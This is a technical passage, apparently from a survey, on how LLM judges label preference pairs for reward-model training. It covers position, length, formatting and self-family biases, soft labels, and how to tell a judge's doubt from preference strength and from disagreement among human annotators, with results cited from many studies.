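Another 44% of pairs differ by one point, and only 20% differ by two or more. The real tie rate is probably higher than 36%, because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. For example, nearly all responses to an easy prompt get a 5, and most responses to a hard one may get a 3.

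The developer then has to drop the tied pairs, break the ties at random, or count a tie as half a vote for each response. Dropping the pairs wastes the work of sampling them, and breaking ties at random adds labels that are pure noise.

### Asking for the difference in words

The judge can also rate how much better one response is than the other. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked for a letter and then a strength of 1 (slight), 2 (clear) or 3 (decisive). Other scales have five steps, from "A is much better" through "equal" to "B is much better".

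To calculate with these grades, the developer assigns them numbers, such as +1 for "A is slightly better" and −2 for "B is clearly better". The numbers are a convention, so a judge's "clearly better" may not mean twice the difference of "slightly better", and two judges may not use "slightly better" for the same difference.

### Using the whole score distribution

A score of 8 is usually the judge's most likely score, and the probabilities of the other scores contain information too. Suppose the judge assigns these probabilities to the possible scores for the wedding messages (the values are invented).

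| Message | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 8.00 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 7.45 |

The most likely score is 8 for both responses, so the usual method records a tie, but A's mean score is about half a point higher.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using the mean of a judge's score distribution with using its most likely score. Their four judges were GPT-4o and three small open models, all from 2023 or 2024. The test pairs came from RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs with a known better response, and from MT-Bench, where they kept the 1,132 pairs on which all the human judges agreed. A correct verdict earned one point and a tie earned half. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, prompts and datasets.

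When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, using the mean of the score distribution instead of the most likely score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of the improvement came from pairs whose most likely scores were tied. These made up 17% of the pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and the response with the higher mean was the better one about 70% of the time. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

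Even on a scale from 1 to 99, the two responses' most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama, possibly because the models often gave the same few round numbers. Mean scores, rounded to whole numbers, tied on only 3% and 7%.

The two distributions can also give a soft label. If one score is drawn at random from each message's distribution in the table, A scores higher 52.5% of the time, B scores higher 18.75% of the time, and they tie on the rest. Counting each tie as half a win for A gives a label of 0.67. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a closely related measure and found it about as accurate as the mean. They got slightly better results, 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama, by lowering a response's mean when the judge assigned substantial probability to low scores.

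### Why written reasoning narrows the spread

Many developers ask the judge to reason in writing before it gives a verdict. This changes what the probabilities mean, because the judge has usually already written which response is better, and the final letter only repeats that conclusion.

Suppose 70% of the judge's possible lines of reasoning end by favouring A, after which the letter "A" has a probability of 0.99. The other 30% favour B, after which "A" has a probability of 0.01. Averaged over all of them,

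$$P(\text{A}) = 0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.30 \times 0.01 \approx 0.70.$$

But a judge that reasons once will give either 0.99 or 0.01. The uncertainty is in which line of reasoning gets sampled, so the probability of the last token doesn't reflect it. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that reasoning pushed their labels close to 0 or 1, and they reduced the problem by forcing the values back towards the middle. Sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the results recovers the 0.70, but requires more calls to the judge.

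Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning before scoring reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on a nine-point scale. With the mean as the scoring method, judges were also less accurate with reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%.

In forced choices, by contrast, reasoning raised the same Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2%, although GPT-4o still did slightly better without it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found a much clearer benefit with small Qwen 3 models, which have a built-in mode for reasoning at length. Turning it on raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77% to 96% on RewardBench's reasoning tasks and from 60% to 79% on its hardest chat comparisons. It also made the verdicts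 more consistent when the two responses swapped places.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Wang, Zhang and Choi asked for a brief explanation from models that mostly weren't built for long reasoning, and much of the resulting loss was of information in the score distribution. Jayarao and colleagues looked at final verdicts, which don't use that information. For binary labels on tasks with checkable answers, a modern reasoning judge is probably the better choice. A developer who wants a grade from the same judge should run it several times rather than trust the probability at the end of one run.

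### Position bias and order swapping

A judge that sees both responses can favour one because of where it appears in the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this position bias in 21 judges by showing them MT-Bench pairs in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick each slot half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points, picking one slot about 69% of the time. Newer models tended to do better, but GPT-5.4, from March 2026, was still off by 8 points. A judge with a small average bias may still be influenced by position, favouring the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

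The favoured slot varies with the judge and the prompt. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second slot when comparing summaries, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference for either slot. Zarei and colleagues moved the source article from before the summaries to after them, and found that judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Rearranging the prompt can therefore reverse the bias.

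The standard remedy is to ask twice, with the responses in opposite orders. Suppose the judge reads the wedding messages both ways.

| Order shown | Probability that A is better | Binary verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 0.80 | A |
| B first, A second | 0.40 | B |
| Average | 0.60 | A |

The two binary verdicts contradict each other because the judge picked the first message both times. But the judge gave A a higher probability when A came first than it gave B when B came first, and the average of 0.60 preserves that difference.

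One can separate the two influences by assuming that position adds a fixed amount $b$ to the log-odds of whichever message comes first, and that the judge's preference for A's content contributes $d$:

$$d+b=\log\frac{0.80}{0.20}=1.39, \qquad d-b=\log\frac{0.40}{0.60}=-0.41.$$

Solving gives $d = 0.49$ and $b = 0.90$, so position influenced this judge almost twice as much as the messages did. Converting $d$, the average of the two log-odds, back to a probability gives 0.62, slightly more than the 0.60 from averaging the probabilities directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over the two orders, which corresponds to the 0.62.

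However, the average doesn't show that the two readings conflict. A judge that returned 0.60 both times would produce the same label, so a developer who wants to distinguish the two cases has to store both readings.

With binary verdicts, the usual rule is to keep the label if the judge picks the same response in both orders and record a tie if it doesn't, as Soumik did. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Judges Matters* that this rule cancels out pure position-following but also erases any real preference the judge had on the pairs it reversed. Those made up 55% of the pairs in their panel of open models.

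Wang, Zhang and Choi found that much of this lost signal is recoverable. They had Llama-3.1-8B compare each pair of responses in both orders, choosing between "better", "equal" and "worse". When they took the most likely verdict from each order and then combined the two, accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7%, not far above chance. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised it to 73.1%. This second method was somewhat less well calibrated, since it picks a definite winner even on pairs where the judge gave conflicting verdicts in the two orders. Keeping the averaged probability as a soft label avoids most of that problem.

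Pointwise judging has no first and second response, but the order of the score options can still bias it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges scoring from 1 to 5 favour certain positions in the list of scores, and that the favoured position differs between models. Rotating the list evens out this bias, and it clearly improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias.

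The effect of position bias on the training data depends on how the developer orders the responses. If the software shuffles them and asks the judge once, the bias becomes random error. Suppose the judge chooses by position alone on 40% of pairs. Half of those labels, or 20% of the dataset, will be wrong by chance. In the experiment by Abas and colleagues, flipping that share of labels sharply lowered a model's maths score. If the order isn't random, for example because an outside model's response always comes first, the bias consistently favours one source and the policy can learn it.

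The affected pairs are hard to find without the second call. Zarei and colleagues found that the two summaries in a pair were barely more similar when their judges reversed the verdict than when they judged consistently, although judges might be expected to rely on position when the texts are nearly the same. All the summaries were similar to begin with, so the difference may be larger in more varied data.

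### Length and formatting

Swapping the order of the responses does not correct for length bias, because B is the longer wedding message in both orders. Suppose a judge with no length bias would give A a probability of 0.70, and a biased judge adds 1.2 to B's log-odds because B is longer. A's log-odds fall from 0.85 to −0.35, its probability drops to 0.41, and the binary label flips to B. If A had started at 0.90, the binary label would still have been A, but the soft label would have dropped to 0.73.

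Zarei and colleagues found that length was strongly associated with winning. Four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, even though winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. A longer summary can contain more facts, so part of this association may reflect good judgment. When the researchers had the models rewrite their summaries to a fixed length, the average difference fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

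Soumik separated length from content more directly by padding answers to almost three times their length without adding anything useful. An unbiased judge should call the original and padded versions a tie. The table gives the share of verdicts favoring the longer version minus the share favoring the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 |
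| GPT-4o | −4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 |

All five judges could recognise when extra length was useful. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, they chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Norman and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that length bias has become much smaller since 2023. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between verdicts and differences in length never exceeded 0.011. But one of those judges, Llama 3.3 70B, had a correlation of 0.001 even though it favoured padded answers more than any other model in Soumik's test. The results probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of pairs. In ordinary answers, length comes with both useful detail and rambling, and their effects on a judge's verdicts could cancel out. Padding isolates the effect of rambling, which a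 policy could exploit. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge with a near-zero correlation is safe to train against.

A judge with length bias picks the longer response as chosen too often. The policy then learns to write longer responses, and the next round of on-policy pairs starts from these. A judge with the opposite bias, like Claude Sonnet 4 here, would push the policy towards shorter responses.

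Formatting may be an even larger problem. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar markup. Four of the five judges favoured the formatted version by 40 to 76 percentage points on the same kind of measure. Two people who compared a sample of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A policy trained on such labels could easily learn to use headings and bullet points in replies where they don't belong.

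### A judge's preference for its own and related text

Judges may also favour their own text or text from models in the same family. This bias is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with separate reference judgments of their quality.

Awuni and colleagues used a design that needs no reference judgments. They took four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and had a judge from each family compare answers from all four. The answers from a judge's own family came from a smaller or larger model, never from the judge itself. They held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Gemma's answers got 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% from the other three, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and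 Yi and 3.4 for Llama.

The more obvious calculation measures how much more a judge supports its own family than it supports the others. It gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen and roughly zero for Yi, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

Familiarity seems to explain part of the preference. On average, the judges found each token of an answer from their own model family about twice as probable as a token from another family. When Awuni and colleagues added this to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, and it leaves some of the effect unexplained. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Fairness or Fluency?* that most of their judges favoured answers in English over answers in other languages, and that the text's predictability to the judge accounted for only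 part of this.

Not all AI judges favour their own answers or those of related models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *UDA* (2025) reports that some models overrate their own answers compared with other judges and others underrate them. Zarei and colleagues saw no overall self-preference in gpt-oss-120b, which both wrote and judged summaries in their study.

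A judge's preference for its own model family has little effect when both responses come from the policy, because they belong to the same family. It matters much more in pools that mix families. If a Qwen judge picks the chosen response from answers by Qwen, Llama and the policy, it will pick Qwen's answers somewhat too often, and training will shift the policy towards Qwen's style.

A judge's preference for familiar text may still affect on-policy pairs, because one sample can sound more like the judge than another. The LLM-jp-4 team used gpt-oss-120b to write most of the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and later to score the model's own responses. If gpt-oss-120b favours familiar text in this setting, it would give higher scores to the responses that kept most of the style the model had learned from it, whether or not they were more helpful.

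## What a grade can mean: doubt, size of difference, or disagreement among people

Suppose a dataset gives the brief wedding message a soft label of 0.70. That number could be the judge's confidence that the brief message is better, a measure of how much better it is, or the share of people who would choose it. These three quantities can differ widely for the same pair, and each needs to be handled differently in training.

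### Three quantities and three test pairs

Let $d_i$ be the value reader $i$ places on response A minus the value they place on response B, so that the reader prefers A when $d_i$ is positive. Preference strength is the size of $d_i$, or how much better the reader finds one response than the other. Annotator subjectivity is the variation in $d_i$ among careful readers, and its simplest summary is the share $s$ of readers who prefer A. Doubt is a judge's uncertainty about something that has an answer, such as whether A's arithmetic is correct. A calculator or more time can remove doubt without changing anyone's taste.

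A tired reader who misreads response A also adds variation to the labels, but that variation is error rather than subjectivity, because the same reader would change the label after a second look.

Three pairs show that these quantities can differ widely. In the typo pair, B is identical to A except that it corrects one spelling mistake. Everyone prefers B, but only slightly. In the wedding pair, suppose half of readers strongly prefer the brief message and half strongly prefer the warm one. In the interest pair, the user asks what £1,000 grows to in ten years at 5%, compounded once a year. A gives the right answer, £1,628.89, and B gives £1,647.01, the figure for monthly compounding. Anyone who checks will strongly prefer A, but a judge that must reply immediately with a letter may be completely uncertain which answer is right.

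| Pair | Careful readers who prefer A | Difference for a typical reader | Judge's doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0% | Small | None |
| Wedding | 50% | Large, in opposite directions | None about the facts |
| Interest | 100% | Large | Total |

All three pairs could get the same label. "B is slightly better" is the natural grade for the typo pair, but a judge would also give it to the wedding messages if it rates both well and slightly favours warmth, or to the interest question if it rates B's working as a little tidier. A label of 0.5 is just as ambiguous, because it could mean a typo too trivial to count, an even split of opinion, or a guess.

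Each pair needs a different remedy. The policy should learn from the typo pair, but only a little. The interest pair needs a better label, which a judge with a calculator can supply. A better judge would not settle the wedding pair, because the missing information is what this particular user wants.

A judge can also change its verdict on the same pair from one run to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats this variation as a separate source of uncertainty.

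### Why Bradley-Terry can't separate size from agreement

Bradley-Terry uses the reward gap to represent both the size of a difference and how much readers agree, with $s = \sigma(\Delta)$. If 99% of readers prefer the corrected version in the typo pair, the gap has to be $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, which is very large for a spelling mistake. If the gap is 0.1, the model predicts that only 52% of readers will prefer the correction. An even split on the wedding pair forces the gap to 0, which would mean the messages are equally good, although no reader thinks they are.

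One could repair this by letting the amount of variation differ between pairs. Suppose each reader's difference is the gap $\Delta$ plus random variation with scale $\tau$. Then

$$s = \sigma(\Delta/\tau).$$

A gap of 0.1 with $\tau = 0.02$ gives $\sigma(5) = 0.993$, which fits the typo pair well. But a gap of 10 with $\tau = 2$ gives the same share. However many binary choices a developer collects, they reveal only the ratio of the gap to $\tau$. To separate the gap from $\tau$, the developer needs another kind of measurement, such as each person's stated strength of preference.

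### From one judge's hesitation to a divided public

Some of the appeal of finer scales is that they seem to capture annotator subjectivity, even with one label per pair. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People differ, so every pair has some share $s$ of people who prefer A.
2. A single binary label is 0 or 1 and can't record a share such as 0.70.
3. Given a finer scale, a rater who hesitates or has only a weak preference will choose a middle step.
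4. Raters hesitate most, and have the weakest preferences, on the pairs that divide people most.
5. So a middle step indicates a divided population, and finer scales reflect subjectivity.

Premise 1 is safe. Premise 2 is true but proves little, because binary labels from a hundred people would estimate a share of 0.70 quite well, while a finely graded label from one person still reflects only that person's opinion. Premise 3 is plausible, though it already treats hesitation and weak preference as the same thing.

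The argument depends mainly on premise 4, and the test pairs contradict it in both directions. Readers all prefer the version with the typo corrected, even though each would call it only "slightly better", and readers of the wedding pair split evenly without any of them hesitating.

The premise holds when opinions cluster around a single average. Suppose $d_i$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and readers say "slightly" when $d_i$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the average is 0, so that readers split evenly, 38% of them will say "slightly". If the average is 2, so that 98% prefer A, only 6% will. One "slightly" is then decent evidence of a close split. Now suppose readers form two equal camps, with averages of 3 and −3 and the same standard deviation within each. Opinion still splits evenly, but only 0.6% of readers will say "slightly". In a dataset with many pairs like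 that, a "slightly" would suggest agreement.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators labelled each pair. In 11% of the pairs in one dataset and 15% in the other, at least one annotator strongly preferred the first response and at least one other strongly preferred the second.

On average, though, stated strength does carry some information about other people's choices. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, in which annotators grade each pair from −3 to 3. It withheld one annotator's label and found support for a link between stronger grades from the others and this annotator choosing the same response. However, the test used only pairs on which the remaining annotators all chose the same response. With two remaining annotators, a pair on which people are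 evenly divided passes that filter only half the time. The paper also notes that the result doesn't show that the steps are evenly spaced or that the grades are calibrated, and that it can't separate a larger gap from less variation.

*ResponseRank* (2025) treats strength of preference and agreement among annotators as distinct signals. It tests both by training reward models on MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair. Measuring strength by how much the annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.0 percentage points over plain Bradley-Terry. Using the strength that annotators stated themselves raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Part of the difference must come from pooling four labels, which makes agreement less noisy than one person's "slightly". Still, a developer who wants to know how much people disagree does better to ask several of them.

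An AI judge's hesitation is even weaker evidence than a human rater's that people would disagree, because the human rater is at least one of those people. The AI judge may instead give a middle grade because it can't do the arithmetic involved, or because it favours whichever response comes first.

### Telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75%

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators in the guidelines that "slightly better" means 75% of the population think the response is better, and that "slightly worse" means 25% do. Training could then use a "slightly better" label directly, as $\ell = 0.75$ in the cross-entropy loss.

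Defining "slightly better" as preferred by about three quarters of people has two advantages over leaving "slightly" vague. Annotators who follow the definition use the word for the same thing, and a developer can check their labels. If a hundred new people vote on each pair labelled "slightly better", about three quarters of the votes should favour the response the annotator chose.

But the instruction changes the question from "How much better is this?" to "How many people would prefer it?" Everyone prefers the correction in the typo pair, so an annotator who follows the instruction has to choose the strongest grade, and the dataset doesn't record that the difference hardly matters. The wedding pair gets "same" because readers are evenly split, even though no individual reader finds the two answers equally good. For the interest pair, the instruction could be harmful, because if the monthly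 figure misled most people, the correct label under the instruction would favour the wrong answer.

Annotators also can't observe the number they have to report. Someone who finds the warm wedding message unbearable has to guess how many people would love it, and may well guess too low. Liu, Pan and colleagues accept that annotators have to guess, and assume that individual labels are correct on average. Asking each annotator for a personal preference and counting the answers avoids the guess, but requires several annotators per pair.

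### Why people disagree about responses

*Diverging Preferences*, which Zhang and colleagues first released in 2024, covers old models, but its account of why people disagree is still useful. They studied the individual annotations behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four annotators who chose a response or a tie and said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators who scored both responses separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference in these scores as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

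A pair counted as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotation was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

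| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

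Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends. A task is underspecified when the two responses follow different but reasonable interpretations of it. For example, a user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. In one response the model describes itself as a robust database, and in the other it displays a command prompt and waits for input.

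Zhang and colleagues find that factors such as style and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator mistakes. The direction of this result is convincing, but the exact share is less so. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and they agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A disagreement caused by carelessness would also have looked like a difference in taste if the two responses differed in length.

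The errors category covers pairs in which a response contains a mistake. Some annotators may have missed the mistake, which is a failure of checking, as in the interest pair. Others may have noticed it but judged it minor, so even this category isn't purely annotator error.

### How reward models treat divided pairs

A reward model can give divided pairs a larger reward gap than ties, even though one might hope for a small gap when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. One model learned to predict the annotators' scores in HelpSteer2, with each pair's labels merged into one. Its average gap between the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most of them called a tie, and 1.22 when they were divided. The gap rose to 1.34 for divided pairs with strong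 preferences on both sides.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well a small reward gap in Bradley-Terry models identified pairs that strongly divided annotators. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, no better than guessing. Training on each annotator's label instead of the majority choice didn't help.

Their alternative gives each response a mean reward and a variance, so the difference between two responses' rewards follows a normal distribution. Differences between −0.5 and 0.5 count as a tie, those up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and larger ones as a significant preference. Training fits the probability of each range to the share of annotators who gave that label.

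This model can distinguish the typo pair from the wedding pair. If the difference has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, 99% of readers should call B slightly better. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3, about 31% should significantly prefer A, another 31% should significantly prefer B, and only 13% should call it a tie. A plain average would be 0 in the second case, making the pair look like a tie.

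The improvement was modest. Scores for identifying divided pairs rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting which response people preferred. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work on four datasets with several annotations per comparison. Both approaches depend on labels from more than one person, which a single judge using a finer scale doesn't provide.

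### How judges treat divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also ran a standard AI judge prompt on the same kinds of pairs and recorded how often it named a winner instead of a tie.

| What the annotators did | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
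| Disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge could detect to some extent when people found two responses equal, but it showed almost no sign of detecting when they disagreed strongly. This fits the difference between a weak preference and disagreement among people, because the responses in a strongly divided pair really do differ, which gives a judge ample grounds for preferring one.

The judge's choices on these pairs were also systematic. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. When both responses were refusals, it favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help and usually rejected those that plainly said the model could not comply. For underspecified prompts, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to responses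 that asked which reading the user meant. A policy trained on such labels would learn to treat one side of each dispute as the better answer.

### When one rater finds both answers defensible

A single reader can also lack a definite preference because more than one answer seems right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reasonable reading of the guidelines and harmless on another. A rater who has to answer "yes" or "no" picks one, and the label doesn't record that the other was just as acceptable.

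Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice with a response set, in which the rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply. Forced choices alone don't show which response sets produced them. Suppose half the raters of one comment think only "yes" is right and half think only "no" is. For another comment, every rater thinks both answers are defensible and picks one at random. Both comments get a 50–50 vote, but "yes" is acceptable to half the raters of the first comment and all the raters of the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task instructions specify how to choose when more than one answer is reasonable.

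This distorts the usual way of validating a judge, which is to count how often it agrees with people, because the agreement score partly measures how each side answers borderline cases. A judge that identifies the same borderline comments as people do, but answers "yes" to them where people answer "no", will score lower than a judge that has a weaker grasp of the task but shares the human habit of answering "no".

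Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on eleven rating tasks, including relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They sampled each model ten times per item with both kinds of question. The models differed widely in how they resolved borderline cases. For summary fluency, the estimated chance that a model that chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

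When the researchers used forced choices to rank the judges on the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small came second from last. When they used response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's allow-or-block decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. The final conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models, and the largest loss it reports from choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement is 31%.

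These are worst cases, and they partly depend on a simulation. The researchers had only forced-choice labels from people, so they simulated the human response sets under a range of assumptions about how people resolve borderline cases. When people and judges resolve these cases similarly, the ordinary ranking may be fine.

Their first recommendation, which takes the least effort, is to write tasks that tell raters what to do when several answers are defensible, for instance by offering a "maybe" or "tie" option with a stated meaning. If that isn't possible, raters should give response sets, and developers should compare the probability that each side accepts each answer. A developer who already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample of items and use it to correct the rest. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as full response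 sets. With forced choices alone, comparing the whole distribution of votes is usually better than comparing majority labels.

In preference pairs, a tie needs a definition, because a reader might choose it either when they like both wedding messages or when they think the two are equally bad. The instruction "Choose a tie if you would be happy to receive either response" limits ties to the first case.

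### The same items, scored and compared

How a developer asks the question also affects which pairs people appear to disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs from an Anthropic dataset in two formats. In one, the students scored each response alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared the two responses and either marked one as a little or much better or chose neither. The same two students labelled each pair in both formats, with the order reshuffled.

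Neither format produced more agreement overall. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for graded comparisons. When the researchers reduced both to a simple preference, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40. This goes against the common assumption that comparing is easier than scoring, at least for these annotators and with deliberately general instructions.

Students were also often inconsistent between formats. The preference implied by a student's two scores for a pair matched the preference they stated directly only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a "no preference" in one format, and few were outright reversals.

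The pairs that caused disagreement were largely different in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev marked an item as ambiguous when its two labels were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrelated sets would have an overlap of about 0.11. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the task than on the item. That may be too strong, because with only two annotators, one mistaken label can make an item ambiguous in one format and not the other, which would lower the overlap even if some pairs were divisive. Still, the low overlap means that a measured split depends on the question asked as well as the pair. If a developer has responses scored separately, the spread of those scores may not show how people would split if they saw both.

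### Do AI judges predict how people will split?

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another while knowing nothing about their disagreements. Suppose 70% of people prefer A. A judge that always answers "A" matches a random person 70% of the time. Two random people match with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58.$$

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. The procedure leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how well the model and the excluded person represent the rest. A model that passes may be a good replacement for one annotator but still a poor guide to how many people would disagree with it.

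Claims that judges do especially well on contested items need similar care. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three software engineering benchmarks in which people had rated code summaries, commit messages and the readability of code. Earlier comparisons scored the judge against the median of several human ratings, but scored people against one another's individual ratings, which are noisier. Selecting items on which those same people disagreed also guarantees low human agreement. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people at judging whether the content was adequate, but a human rater scored as if they were the judge showed the same apparent advantage.

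When He and colleagues compared like with like, the best judges from all three original studies fell below the human baseline overall. Three models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models can predict disagreement. They asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters to predict human labels for hate speech, emotions and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2, and told them to consider why people might disagree. If a share $p$ of annotators chooses one label, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at an even split. For HelpSteer2, the correlation between predicted and actual variance averaged 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the prompting method, and the best single result was 0.23.

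These correlations somewhat understate the models' ability, because the variance among a few annotators is a noisy measure. The models also did poorly on a second test, and that result is harder to excuse. On HelpSteer2 pairs where between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, the best model's predicted share was off by 0.18 on average. Always answering 0.5 would have been off by at most 0.17.

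How well a judge's grade reflects disagreement among people depends heavily on how the developer asks for it. Ni and colleagues compared asking the model to state the share of people who would choose a label with asking it ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. The stated share correlated better with human variance in 95% of 120 comparisons, but counting was better at finding the majority label. Ten votes from one judge measure how much that judge's answer varies, which seems to have little to do with how much people vary.

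Models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models on the items people disagreed on most, winning only 18% of 50 comparisons. But writing brief reasoning usually helped the chat models. In a sample the researchers read, the reasoning models' outputs were mostly written as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models' outputs discussed people with different backgrounds. The reasoning models tested were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller versions of it, so newer ones may behave differently.

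Ni and colleagues also explain why calibration doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 60% of people choose one label and 40% the other, and the majority label counts as correct. A judge that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that item, because its answer is right. But if the 100% is read as the share of people who chose that label, it leaves out the 40% who disagree.

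Using many different judges helps less than one might expect. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label language-inference items, such as whether one sentence follows from another, for which many human labels exist. Measured against the human distribution, the models' votes had the same average squared error as 2.3, 3.4 and 3.75 randomly chosen human labels would have on the three tasks. The models share many of their errors, so adding more judges like them would raise these figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

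Three people's labels are a crude measure of a population's opinion, because even if the population is evenly split, three people chosen at random will all agree one time in four. A panel of 32 judges may still be good value, but a developer can't get past that limit by adding similar judges.

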